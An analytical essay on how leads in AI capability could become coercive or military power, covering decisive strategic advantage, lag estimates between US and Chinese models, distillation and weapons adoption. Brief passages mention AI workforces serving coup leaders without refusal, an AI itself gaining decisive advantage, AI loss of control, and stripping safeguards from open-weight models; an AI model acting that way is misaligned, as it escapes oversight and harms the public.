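# Unequal AI capability and international security: how a lead could become coercive power, and what that does to stability

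## What a capability gap is and when it gives power over others

A capability gap is a difference between two actors in what their artificial intelligence (AI) lets them do. One side may have better models, more computing power or wider access to the same models, or it may have started using them sooner. The gap matters for international security because AI is general-purpose. A model that writes good commercial software can also search a military network for weaknesses, so a commercial lead can become a means of threatening, harming or protecting others.

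In one hypothetical case, a state has models that can find flaws in the software running its rival's power grid and part of its army, and the rival cannot find those flaws itself. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, raised a version of this case with a US Senate subcommittee, asking what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of human ones. In a second case, a dozen people with no government behind them use a model to make a biological weapon, which once took a state programme. Unlike the state, this group has no lead over its target, which has more scientists, more computers and probably better models. The group has gained *uplift*, an increase in what it can do because it has access to an AI system. The danger depends on whether their society's defences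 have improved as much.

### Four different gaps

Discussions of "the gap" tend to conflate at least four things. Most strategic writing is about gaps between states, especially the United States and China. Only relative capability matters for this kind of gap, so a state can fall behind even as its own AI keeps improving.

A small group can also gain power over its own state while the country gains nothing on its rivals. The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), points to work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on AI-enabled coups. In such coups, heads of state, military officers or leaders of AI projects command an AI workforce loyal only to them. People who seize or hold power by force have so far needed soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse,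 and an AI workforce that never refuses would remove that check.

Companies can also have a lead over governments. One difficulty for Washington, according to Mitre, is that the government is not the one developing this technology. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI, think it plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country. A government still has laws, police and a procurement budget, so a company's technical lead need not give it power over the state. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, add that foreign observers may not distinguish between a company and its government. When Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the firm's abilities as an extension of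 American state power.

The last gap is a non-state attacker's advantage over a society, as with the dozen people above. The attacker may well be using a worse model than the police have. The advantage depends on how hard it is to do harm compared with preventing it, so a society that leads in every field of research can still be at a disadvantage. Fearon guesses that AI's most worrying effects on national security will come from this gap, through wider access to weapons of mass destruction and campaigns that destroy public trust.

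Measures against one of these gaps can widen another. A government that takes control of the best models to stay ahead of a foreign rival also determines who at home could misuse them. Sharing models widely instead helps both weaker states and attackers catch up.

### Threats, retaliation and defence

*Coercion* means getting another actor to do or not do something by threatening harm. A state coerces its rival if it threatens to black out the rival's cities unless it gets a trade concession, but not if it blacks them out without making a demand, because the rival then has nothing to bargain over. *Compellence* is coercion that demands a change in what the target is already doing, such as recalling a fleet that has sailed. *Deterrence* keeps the target from acting, either by threatening punishment or by making success look unlikely. For example, a state can deter a fleet from sailing by lining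 its coast with missiles that would sink most of the ships.

The strongest form of deterrence rests on a *second-strike capability*, which means having nuclear forces that can survive an attack and inflict unacceptable damage in return. A missile submarine hidden at sea gives a country this capability even if an enemy destroys every base on land. Fearon, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, argues that the main novelty of nuclear weapons is that their owner can devastate an enemy's population without first defeating its army. Losing the conventional war therefore no longer leaves a state helpless.

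The *offence-defence balance* is how much a defender must spend or achieve to offset a given effort by an attacker. If an attacker can find a flaw with a thousand dollars of computing, and the defender must spend a hundred thousand to find and repair it first, the balance favours offence. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its preferred outcomes on all rivals and keep that position. A state would have one if it could disarm every nuclear rival without suffering unacceptable damage, and then stop them all from rearming.

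### How decisive strategic advantage became a policy term

Much of the argument about AI and world order depends on that last idea, whose meaning has shifted. It comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), named for hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every cognitive task. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), part of an online reading guide to the book, gives Bostrom's definition as technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". Bostrom had in mind an advantage held by a single AI project, or by the AI itself. He asked whether the holder would use it to form a "singleton", one decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems. Much depended on how quickly AI improved. Leading technology projects have tended to run a few months to a few years ahead of the next one. If AI went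 from modest to overwhelming ability in less time than that, the runner-up would still be far behind when the leader reached overwhelming ability.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected in the same guide. He argued that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a better method still does research more slowly than everyone else put together. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the world. In the discussion underneath, he added that a 1,000-fold rise would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. He found such a jump conceivable but unlikely.

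In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that a lead in AI could become decisive without a sudden jump in capability. He assumed that AI progress would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest nation could have conquered the whole world as it had stood 30 years earlier. No nation ever got 30 years ahead of all the others, but an equivalent lead in AI would be three years at 10 times the speed and less than four months at 100 times. He saw at least a 30 percent chance that such a future would include a single project or AI able to gain a decisive strategic advantage, though he conceded that he was no historian.

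In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his series *Situational Awareness*, that a state's lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much as the American-led coalition's technology did in the Gulf War of 1991. By his figures, the coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years and won the ground war in 100 hours, with 292 coalition deaths and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi deaths. He thought the advantage from superintelligence would likely hold even against nuclear deterrents.

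Neither analogy supports that last step. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and Kokotajlo's examples (ironclad ships, fighter aircraft, colonial conquest) come from contests in which the loser could not destroy the winner's cities. A state thirty years ahead of its rivals today would still face nuclear missiles on submarines, which already existed thirty years ago. The case for nuclear dominance therefore has to rest on Aschenbrenner's separate reasons for thinking that AI could find and disable such weapons.

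In more recent policy writing, Patell and Guest use a definition from a forthcoming paper by Coates, under which the holder can secure its preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and sustain that position indefinitely. To meet this definition, they note, the holder would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to an acceptable level, which requires a set of demanding technical conditions. They doubt that this is possible, and Coates concludes that it is unlikely. Earlier writing treated the inventiveness of the rest of the world as the main obstacle, whereas this work focuses on the warheads that would survive a first strike.

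### RAND's five problems

Decisive advantage is only the extreme case. In February 2025, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, an American research organisation, set out a broader range of five problems that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would pose for national security, and Mitre presented them to the Senate a month later. AGI here means AI with human-level or better ability across a wide variety of cognitive tasks.

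Two of the five concern the balance between states. A "wonder weapon" would favour the first state to develop it. Mitre's example is a "splendid first cyber strike" that leaves the victim unable to strike back in cyberspace. A "systemic shift" would be broader. AI might change whether forces can hide from those looking for them, whether precision beats numbers, or whether central command works better than dispersed command. Here Mitre draws on the history of military innovation, in which the ability to adopt a technology has mattered more than being first to the breakthrough. A country could therefore end up stronger even if another invented the technology first.

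The problem of empowered non-experts corresponds to the attacker's gap over a society. Mitre imagines AI as a "malicious mentor" that explains, step by step, how to make a dangerous weapon. He grants that someone who knows how to build the weapon still has to build it, but he expects AI agents, which carry out tasks themselves, to do some of that work.

Instability is better seen as a consequence of asymmetry, real or imagined. States may act on what they believe a rival is about to achieve, so they could start a war over a gap that never opens. The remaining problem, artificial entities that act on their own, is mainly about loss of control over AI and is less directly related to gaps between human actors. The list is incomplete as a guide to asymmetry because none of the five problems directly covers a group that uses AI against its own state, or a company that becomes more powerful than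 its government.

Fearon reviews the same list and judges wonder weapons and systemic shifts too unlikely to justify intensive arms racing or pre-emptive attack. He would give more attention to non-experts and, to some extent, instability. He says he has no considered view on artificial entities.

### Four links between a lead and power

Much of this disagreement is about what has to happen after one side pulls ahead. For a lead to become coercive power, four things must hold:

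1. One actor has a lead, in something that matters, for long enough to use it.
2. It can turn the lead into a usable capability.
3. It can make a credible threat with that capability.
4. The target has no effective counter.

A higher score on a test of AI models is evidence for the first of these at most. It says little about who controls the better model, or whether anyone has put it to work. KatjaGrace pointed out that all the copies of an AI program might together outperform the rest of humanity and still confer no strategic advantage, because different parties would control different copies. **A gap in test scores is not yet a gap in power.**

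A country can have large AI resources and still gain little usable capability from them. Pruet and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the AI chips in the United States could produce, in a day, several times the text of all the books ever written. They also judged that output on this scale was not yet changing the foundations of national power, either because the models were too weak or because nobody had found the right way to use them. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told them that the military impact depends mostly on assimilation, since abundant capability is no use to a military that cannot absorb it. Fearon likewise argues that a brilliant AI-generated design for a drone swarm would still need factories and production processes, and then thousands of decisions inside a military whose members disagree.

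A threat is credible only if the target believes that the capability exists, that its owner would use it, and that giving in would prevent the harm. The first belief is hard to create when the capability is a secret software flaw, because proving that the flaw exists may show the target what to repair. These beliefs matter only for coercion, since an attacker who wants mass death, or a faction that seizes the ministries outright, does not need to persuade anyone.

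A state can counter a leader's advantage without matching its technology. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet Fearon observes that its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. American superiority also hasn't given Washington any noticeable ability to make North Korea stop developing those weapons. The United States has the lead and the usable forces, but it lacks a threat that the North Korean leadership finds worse than giving in, and an answer to the retaliation that might follow if it carried one out.

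A lead gives coercive power only if all four links hold. If each had an illustrative 70 percent chance of holding, given the ones before it, all four would hold about 24 percent of the time. But the links may hold or fail together. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would also automate factories, multiply drones and improve missile defence, so a large enough lead would both supply the usable capability and remove the counters. Fearon replies that some obstacles would remain because no amount of intelligence can reveal information that an adversary has kept out of reach, or allow a rehearsal of a disarming strike against a real nuclear arsenal. If he is right, the later links can fail however wide the gap becomes.

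## How a lead in AI widens or closes

A lead in AI can be measured in months or in capability. The *lag* in months is the time since the leader first had a model as good as the follower's best one today. If AI is improving faster than before, a follower that stays four months behind still falls further behind in what its AI can do, because the leader gains more in four months than it used to.

### What a four-month lag is worth

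Suppose a measure of capability doubles every *D* months and the follower is *L* months behind. The leader's score is then 2^(*L*/*D*) times the follower's, because *L*/*D* is the number of doublings that fit into the lag. For a lag of four months:

| Doubling time | Doublings in four months | Leader's score relative to follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 0.57 | about 1.5 times |
| 4 months | 1 | 2 times |
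| 2 months | 2 | 4 times |

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by the research organisation METR that the length of tasks AI can complete on its own doubles every seven months. METR has since estimated shorter doubling times.

**When progress accelerates, a follower that stays the same number of months behind therefore falls further behind in capability.** If the doubling time fell from four months to two, the follower would have to halve its lag to keep the ratio between the leader's capability and its own at 2. Kokotajlo used the same reasoning to argue that a lead of less than four months could be decisive if history ran 100 times faster.

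The ratio measures task length or a test score, not power. A fourfold difference might matter a great deal if only the longer tasks included breaking into a missile-warning network, and very little if both sides' models could already do that. The formula also works only with a measure that doubles, so most published scores, which are percentages or index points, can't go into it directly.

### AI that speeds up AI research

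Human researchers currently limit how fast AI improves. Amadori and colleagues describe how people who expect one actor to dominate think this limit would disappear. Once AI systems can do most of the research, better systems do better research, which produces still better systems. If chips or electricity then run short, AI may help to design faster chips and produce them sooner. The first actor to reach this point would be impossible to catch, even if its lead was small, because the gap could only grow. Aschenbrenner thinks a few months could then separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told investors the makers of the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

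A feedback loop does not by itself increase the leader's proportional advantage. If capability *C* grows in proportion to itself, so that d*C*/d*t* = *kC*, the doubling time is constant. A follower *L* months behind on the same path then stays *L* months behind, and the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's stays the same. The ratio rises only if growth is faster than proportional, as in d*C*/d*t* = *kC*^(1+*p*) with *p* above zero, because the doubling time then shrinks. Even then, the follower would reach every level *L* months after the leader. If it never does, something else must have held it back, such as a shortage of chips or an attack by the leader during those months.

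Many specialists do expect a large acceleration. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts. More than half thought it at least as likely as not that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years after AI outperforms humans at most tasks. If the seven-month doubling time also became ten times shorter, a four-month lag would mean trailing by a factor of about 50. But the respondents were guessing about conditions nobody has seen, and Fearon's point about factories and production applies here too.

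AI companies report that AI is doing a growing share of their research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude had "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Also in September, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, and the news site Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the system completed successfully.

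These figures measure how much labour AI contributes, not how much sooner the next model arrives. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would run only about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be smaller, because experiments also have to wait for chips, or larger, if AI tries ideas that people would never have had time for. Neither company's figures show that each generation of models speeds up the next without a matching increase in staff or computing power, which a self-sustaining loop would require.

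Kirgis and colleagues (2026) also found a limit in an outside test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, which gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are weak evidence, and models have improved since. Still, research includes deciding which results are worth having, and an automated loop would have to do that well. Rendall and colleagues seem about right to suggest only that we are "arguably" seeing early stages of self-reinforcing progress, given how much AI engineering now relies on AI coding agents.

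### Computing power and unreleased models

An actor with more chips can train larger models, run more experiments, and run more copies of the models it already has. The extra copies would matter far more if they were doing research, because chips would then substitute for staff. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's performance in GPU clusters, the linked groups of chips that train and run AI, and China had 15 percent. Segal thinks that if the best models keep needing enormous resources and can improve themselves rapidly, countries such as India and Japan will never catch up.

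China's other advantages do little to make up for its shortage of advanced chips. It generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that China is limited by its supply of advanced chips and memory, and that spare power cannot become computing without them. The shortage also makes it harder for Chinese companies to recruit researchers. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025. Qian attributes Chinese companies' difficulty in attracting such researchers partly to lower pay and partly to the lack of computing power for trying out new ideas.

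Yet a fivefold advantage in computing has produced a lead of months rather than years. One reason may be that a follower needs far fewer chips to reach a level that someone else has already reached. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150 on an index of general capability from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Less than six months later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored 148. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about one eleventh of the computing that OpenAI had used for training. Epoch labels its GPT-5 figure "speculative", so the true ratio may be quite different. If the estimate is even roughly right, concentrated computing power would do more to determine who reaches the frontier first than to keep others from reaching the same level later.

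A leader can also keep its best model to itself. Its own researchers then benefit from the model, while rivals cannot use it or learn from its answers. Outsiders cannot test it either, so the gap may be wider than they know. Epoch warns that its estimates of the gap may be too low because leading companies hold back models for commercial and competitive reasons as well as for safety. Government limits on foreign access to models have some of the same effects as withholding them.

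### Four ways to catch up

An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters the developer publishes, so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. A release brings everyone up to that model's level at once, including governments and small groups that could never have trained it, but doesn't change the distance between that model and the frontier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that developers cannot undo such a release, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that users can remove the safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less.

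*Distillation* means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The follower sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This gives the follower some of what the leader paid to discover. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers in September 2026 of extracting capabilities from advanced American models in this way. Beijing rejected the claim and said that many AI companies use distillation. Both claims could be true, because the technique is standard across the industry and the American accusation is about unauthorised access. It is also disputed how much of China's progress comes from distillation, since several of its leading laboratories deny relying on it.

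Distillation works only while the follower can get answers from a stronger model. American companies have begun to hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful to copy, and rivals cannot train on the answers of a model that is used only inside the company. A follower that depended on distillation would also lose its source of progress once it caught up, because there would be no stronger model to learn from.

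Theft could close a gap in models in one step, because the thief would get the trained model. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. But theft would leave a rival's lead in computing power in place. Someone who stole a model from a rival with five times the computing power could run only about a fifth as many copies. If progress were very fast, the stolen model would also soon be out of date, and the thief would have to break in again.

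Followers can also make the same discoveries independently, which is the hardest route for a leader to block. According to Segal's figures, China trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers, though many of them work in the United States. It also helps a laboratory to see a rival's model solve a new kind of problem, because it then knows the problem is solvable, even if the rival publishes nothing about how.

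### How far behind the followers are

Most estimates compare either open-weight models with closed ones or Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons overlap a good deal, because the strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the strongest *frontier models* (the most capable general models at a given time) are closed and American. But China's Alibaba keeps some of its models closed, and Google and OpenAI have published the weights of some of theirs.

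The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has made two of the more careful comparisons. In May 2026 it reported on V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In July its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covered a model that Z.ai, another Chinese company, had released in June. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives the latest figure, from November.

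| Source and date | What it compared | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, general capability | 4 months on average, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, general capability | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and US models, general capability | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and closed models, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
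| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber only | 6 to 7 months |
| Tom's Hardware, November 2026 | Chinese and Western models | Up to 9 months, with no stated method |

Much of the spread comes from the rules for deciding when a follower has caught up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. Because scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from resampled test results and counted the open-weight model as level if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. This rule is generous to the open-weight model, and noisier scores make the lag appear shorter. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

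Epoch also found that the gap averaged 8 points on its index. It compares this to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The point gap therefore fits better with the longer estimates than with the headline figure of four months.

CAISI gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of a correct answer is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to each of five fields. On its scale, each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

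The choice of tests matters as much as the statistics. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind the frontier, while CAISI's put it eight months behind. GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro both scored 96 percent on a high-school mathematics contest, but they scored 78 and 44 percent on a software test that CAISI had built and kept private. Developers may tune their models to public tests, and Epoch thinks that makers of open-weight models do so more aggressively. As an American agency, CAISI may have reasons to find an American lead, though it chose its tests before seeing the results. CAISI and the British institute also used different tests to assess GLM-5.2's cyber capability, and both found it about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier.

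A lag measures past progress, which limits what one can infer from it about the future. GLM-5.2 was four months behind in that it had reached February's level by June 2026. In April, between the releases of Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. An open-weight model would not necessarily reach April's level by August, and AISI warns against reading its result as a prediction. The lag shows how much warning defenders would have had in the past, but the next one could be longer or shorter.

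### Is the US lead over China growing?

In early October 2026, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis that put the American lead at a record low. DeepSeek's latest model had scored 81.1 on the LiveBench test, against 83.4 for Anthropic's best, a gap of about 3 percent, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. Seven weeks later, Tom's Hardware described Chinese companies as slipping back. On the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests, the best American model had 65 points and the best Chinese one 47, or 28 percent fewer.

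These reports conflict less than they appear to. They use different tests, and strong models get similar scores on a test once they can all solve most of it. Artificial Analysis had also just changed its method and added tests on which Chinese models did slightly worse. The gap also usually looks smaller just after a Chinese release than just after an American one. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July but ninth by September, after American companies released newer models.

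The lag might now grow. Tom's Hardware points to tighter US rules on renting computing power in Asian data centres to Chinese companies, and to stronger defences against distillation. It also cites a Reuters report that Z.ai delayed releases because it lacked chips. But the nine-month figure is the least well supported of those above, and the trend in the better-supported ones is unclear. Epoch's estimate for general capability rose from three months (January 2023 to October 2025) to four (early 2026), while AISI's estimate for cyber fell from 6–10 months to 4–7. Epoch's October figure for cyber is near the top of AISI's latest range, but it comes from a different index, so it can't show that the gap has widened again. The strongest defensible claim is probably that the lag is four to eight months, with no clear trend.

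Policymakers may soon have to decide how much to rely on such a number. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in September 2026 that democracies could slow their AI development only by as much as their lead over China, since unslowed Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. On this view, an eight-month lead allows twice as much time for a slowdown as a four-month lead. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and found that nobody had a clear answer. The formula suggests why a fixed number of months would be a poor answer. If doubling times keep falling, a lead of the same length gives its holder a larger advantage every year, and rivals have more to fear from it.

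## From better models to stronger armed forces

A lead of four to eight months in models becomes a military lead only if the leader gets new equipment and methods to its forces first. Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead in models and needs *T*₁ months to turn a model's output into something its forces can use, while the follower needs *T*₂ months. The leader then fields the result *L* + *T*₂ − *T*₁ months before the follower. If the lead is six months and each side needs three months to install a planning program, the leader has the program six months before the follower. But if, with the same lead, a new aircraft takes the leader ten years to field and the follower eight, the follower has it 18 months before the leader.

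**The longer a weapon takes to reach the armed forces, the less a lead in AI models matters compared with how fast each side builds and buys weapons.** RAND's *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026) describes a short window before a discovery spreads to rivals, and urges Washington to build a "conversion machine" that would turn breakthroughs into usable capabilities before rivals do.

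### Research, testing and production

AI can speed up weapon design by comparing far more materials, shapes and circuits than engineers have time for. According to RAND, it works best when a machine can check the answer, as with a mathematical proof. But engineers have to fire a missile to check it, and simulations can replace only some of these tests because the simulations depend on measurements from earlier firings.

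Suppose a missile takes ten years to reach the armed forces, with three years for research and design and seven for testing, tooling, purchasing and training. If AI made the research and design ten times faster, the total would fall only to 7.3 years. The tenfold figure is itself a guess. Pruet and colleagues found very few measurements of AI's effect on science, and experts disagree widely. Microsoft's chief executive wants to compress 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25, while the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warn that AI could slow science down by making flawed theories predict well enough that scientists keep using them.

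Military aircraft offer a discouraging precedent. In 2004 Dov Zakheim, a former Pentagon comptroller, was puzzled that computer-aided design and greater computing power had not at least held costs level. CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law* attributes rising costs to, among other things, mergers among defence companies, contracts that reimburse a company's costs and add a fee, and the way the Pentagon sets requirements. AI design tools would enter the same system. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New report Air Force can't afford runaway R&D, needs more aircraft*, the analyst Venable argues that research has military value only once the Air Force buys enough working systems and keeps them ready. The same article cites an estimate that the new F-47 fighter may not be bought and deployed at full scale even in the 2030s.

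AI may also speed up paperwork and the planning of production lines, but arms factories still need machine tools, explosives, skilled workers and often materials from abroad. In Homeland Security Newswire's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security*, Matan Chorev of RAND cites this dependence on outsiders as one reason the United States and China will find it harder than they hoped to turn AI advantages into geopolitical dominance.

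### Intelligence, planning and command

Software can do more by itself when the work is processing information. AI can sort through more satellite images and intercepted messages than any team of analysts, but it is limited to what sensors have picked up. In June 2026, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and offers commanders options within seconds, though people still select the targets.

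The clearest comparison of AI with human planners is a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base, described in War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff*. An AI system produced plans in under a minute and scored 97 percent for viability, which measured whether a plan could work given limits such as fuel and the mix of forces. Human planners took about 19 minutes and scored 48 percent. However, the trial lasted two weeks, and the vendor had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written material before the software received the problem. One operator called the output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish. In a war, preparing the data might take longer than the planning. The value of saving 18 minutes also depends on the situation, since it matters a great deal when a target is about to move but hardly at all when the fuel will take two days to arrive.

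Better planning could still produce sudden advantages. Pruet and colleagues describe "trap" structures, in which a move looks attractive unless the planner looks far enough ahead. For example, one side might leave a supply depot exposed, knowing that an attacker who takes it will run out of fuel four moves later. An attacker whose software plans only three moves ahead would miss the danger, but one more move of planning would reveal it. A small difference in planning depth could therefore decide the battle. This argument is theoretical, however, and moves in real wars are less predictable than those in a game.

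Faster planning may also let a headquarters manage with fewer people, making the headquarters easier to hide and move. War on the Rocks warns that cutting too many experts creates single points of failure, which an enemy can exploit by attacking the AI systems that remain. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* describes cyber, physical and electromagnetic attacks on the data, algorithms and computing power that military AI depends on.

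Recent wars provide little evidence of how much AI adds to military strength. In the 2026 war on Iran, US forces used AI to synthesise intelligence, help prioritise targets and assemble strike packages, and they struck more than 13,000 targets, according to CNAS's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). But the number of targets struck also depends on aircraft and munitions, so it doesn't measure AI's contribution.

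### Autonomous systems, training and doctrine

Drones are also poor evidence for AI's effect. In his 2024 talk *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, Scharre said that people remotely piloted most of the drones in Ukraine. Those drones depend on a radio link that the enemy can jam. Onboard AI could let a drone keep operating without the link. Copying the software to a thousand more drones would cost almost nothing, but factories would still have to make the airframes, motors and warheads.

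Soldiers then have to learn when to trust the machine, and commanders have to work out tactics for it. RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025) compares this with building a small unit, whose members may recognise one another's gait in the dark. AI can provide simulated opponents and individual tuition, but a unit still needs time to practise together. Military Times' *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields* (2026) reports that in August 2026 RAND researchers urged the US Air Force to treat AI skills in those fields as part of readiness for war. They proposed short certificates that officers could accumulate, but recommended pilot programmes first because there was little evidence on how such certificates work in the military.

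### RAND's four competitions

The most systematic attempt to predict the combined effect is RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., January 2026). It divides warfare into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence.

Some analysts expect AI to favour quantity over quality. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* explains their reasoning with the Lanchester square law, a model of attrition from the First World War. In this model, a force's strength is *qN*², where *q* is the effectiveness of each unit and *N* is the number of units. *N* is squared because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. If 300 jets face 950 cheap drones, and each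 jet is nine times as effective as a drone, the jets have a strength of 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones have a strength of 950² = 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left.

Autonomy matters because it makes large numbers of aircraft affordable. A robotic aircraft needs no cockpit, life support or pilot training, and the RAND team estimates that China's crewed J-20 fighter costs 4.7 times as much as a drone similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. If the 300 jets cost as much as J-20s, the 950 drones would cost about a third less than the jets. With equal spending, each jet would have to be more than 22 times as effective as a drone for the jets to win, since 4.7² is about 22. The RAND team doubts that quality can make up that difference. It treats the nine-to-one advantage of Germany's Me 262 jet over the American P-51D Mustang in 1945 as about the most that either side could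 expect against a sophisticated rival.

But the square law assumes all the drones can join the fight at once. If the aircraft met one at a time, strength would be *qN*, and beating the 300 jets would take more than 2,700 drones, at nearly twice the cost. The nine-to-one ceiling also comes from history, and people who expect AI dominance think AI would break such ceilings. Still, if the RAND team is right, the advantage may go to the side with more factories, even if the other side has the better model.

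The RAND study concludes that better deception could offset much of AI's improvement in detection. AI will quickly combine data from many sensors, but the hiding side can also use AI to direct decoys, fake radio traffic and time its movements for gaps in satellite coverage. The study calls such systems "fog of war machines". Part of its argument is that combining sensor data is *NP-hard*, which means that no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case quickly. But computers often find good approximate answers to NP-hard problems, such as planning delivery routes, so this argument is weaker than it sounds. A better argument is that no amount of computing can distinguish a tank from a decoy if the available sensors record the same signal from both.

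The study favours what armies call *mission command*, in which senior leaders set the aims and local units decide how to achieve them. Headquarters and units at the front each know things the other does not, and AI doesn't remove that difference however well it reasons. This counts against using AI either as a single central planner or to run swarms with no headquarters. A central planner would also need communications that the enemy will try to cut.

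The cyber finding is the most favourable to defenders. Attackers now need only one flaw while defenders must protect everything, but AI could help programmers remove flaws before anyone uses the software. The RAND team expects military networks to become more resilient in the long term, though some attacks will always succeed and the defenders' own AI tools will become targets.

None of these conclusions comes from observing two AI-equipped armies at war, and the authors call their assessment preliminary. They advise Washington not to rely on an unassailable first-mover advantage in AI and to expect sophisticated opponents who adapt. According to ScienceBlog, they think the advantage may go to the side that best manages the transition.

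### What insiders believe about adoption

Pruet and colleagues reached a similar view by interviewing senior national security and economics experts for OpenAI. They name 18 people, mostly from the US government, its nuclear weapons laboratories and policy institutes. The group includes former national security adviser H. R. McMaster, former cyber official Anne Neuberger and OpenAI's own chief economist. The paper sets out three ways in which AI could change relations between states:

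- **Force and deterrence.** AI may speed up militarily useful science, such as the detection of submarines, or make weapons cheaper for small groups.
- **Resources for national power.** Computing power may become as important as older strategic resources. The paper proposes measuring both how much AI output a country can sustain and how quickly it could redirect its computers in an emergency.
- **Understanding rivals.** AI may infer secrets from public information, or make discoveries inside a data centre that no outsider can observe.

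The interviewees often named adoption as the decisive factor. One said that officials lack "visceral belief" rather than information, which supports letting commanders experiment with the tools themselves. Danzig said more bluntly in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* that the Pentagon doesn't need a wake-up call but needs "to get out of bed". OpenAI has a commercial interest in this diagnosis, since the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil to its AI platform in August 2026. Still, the slow progress of US aircraft programmes supports it.

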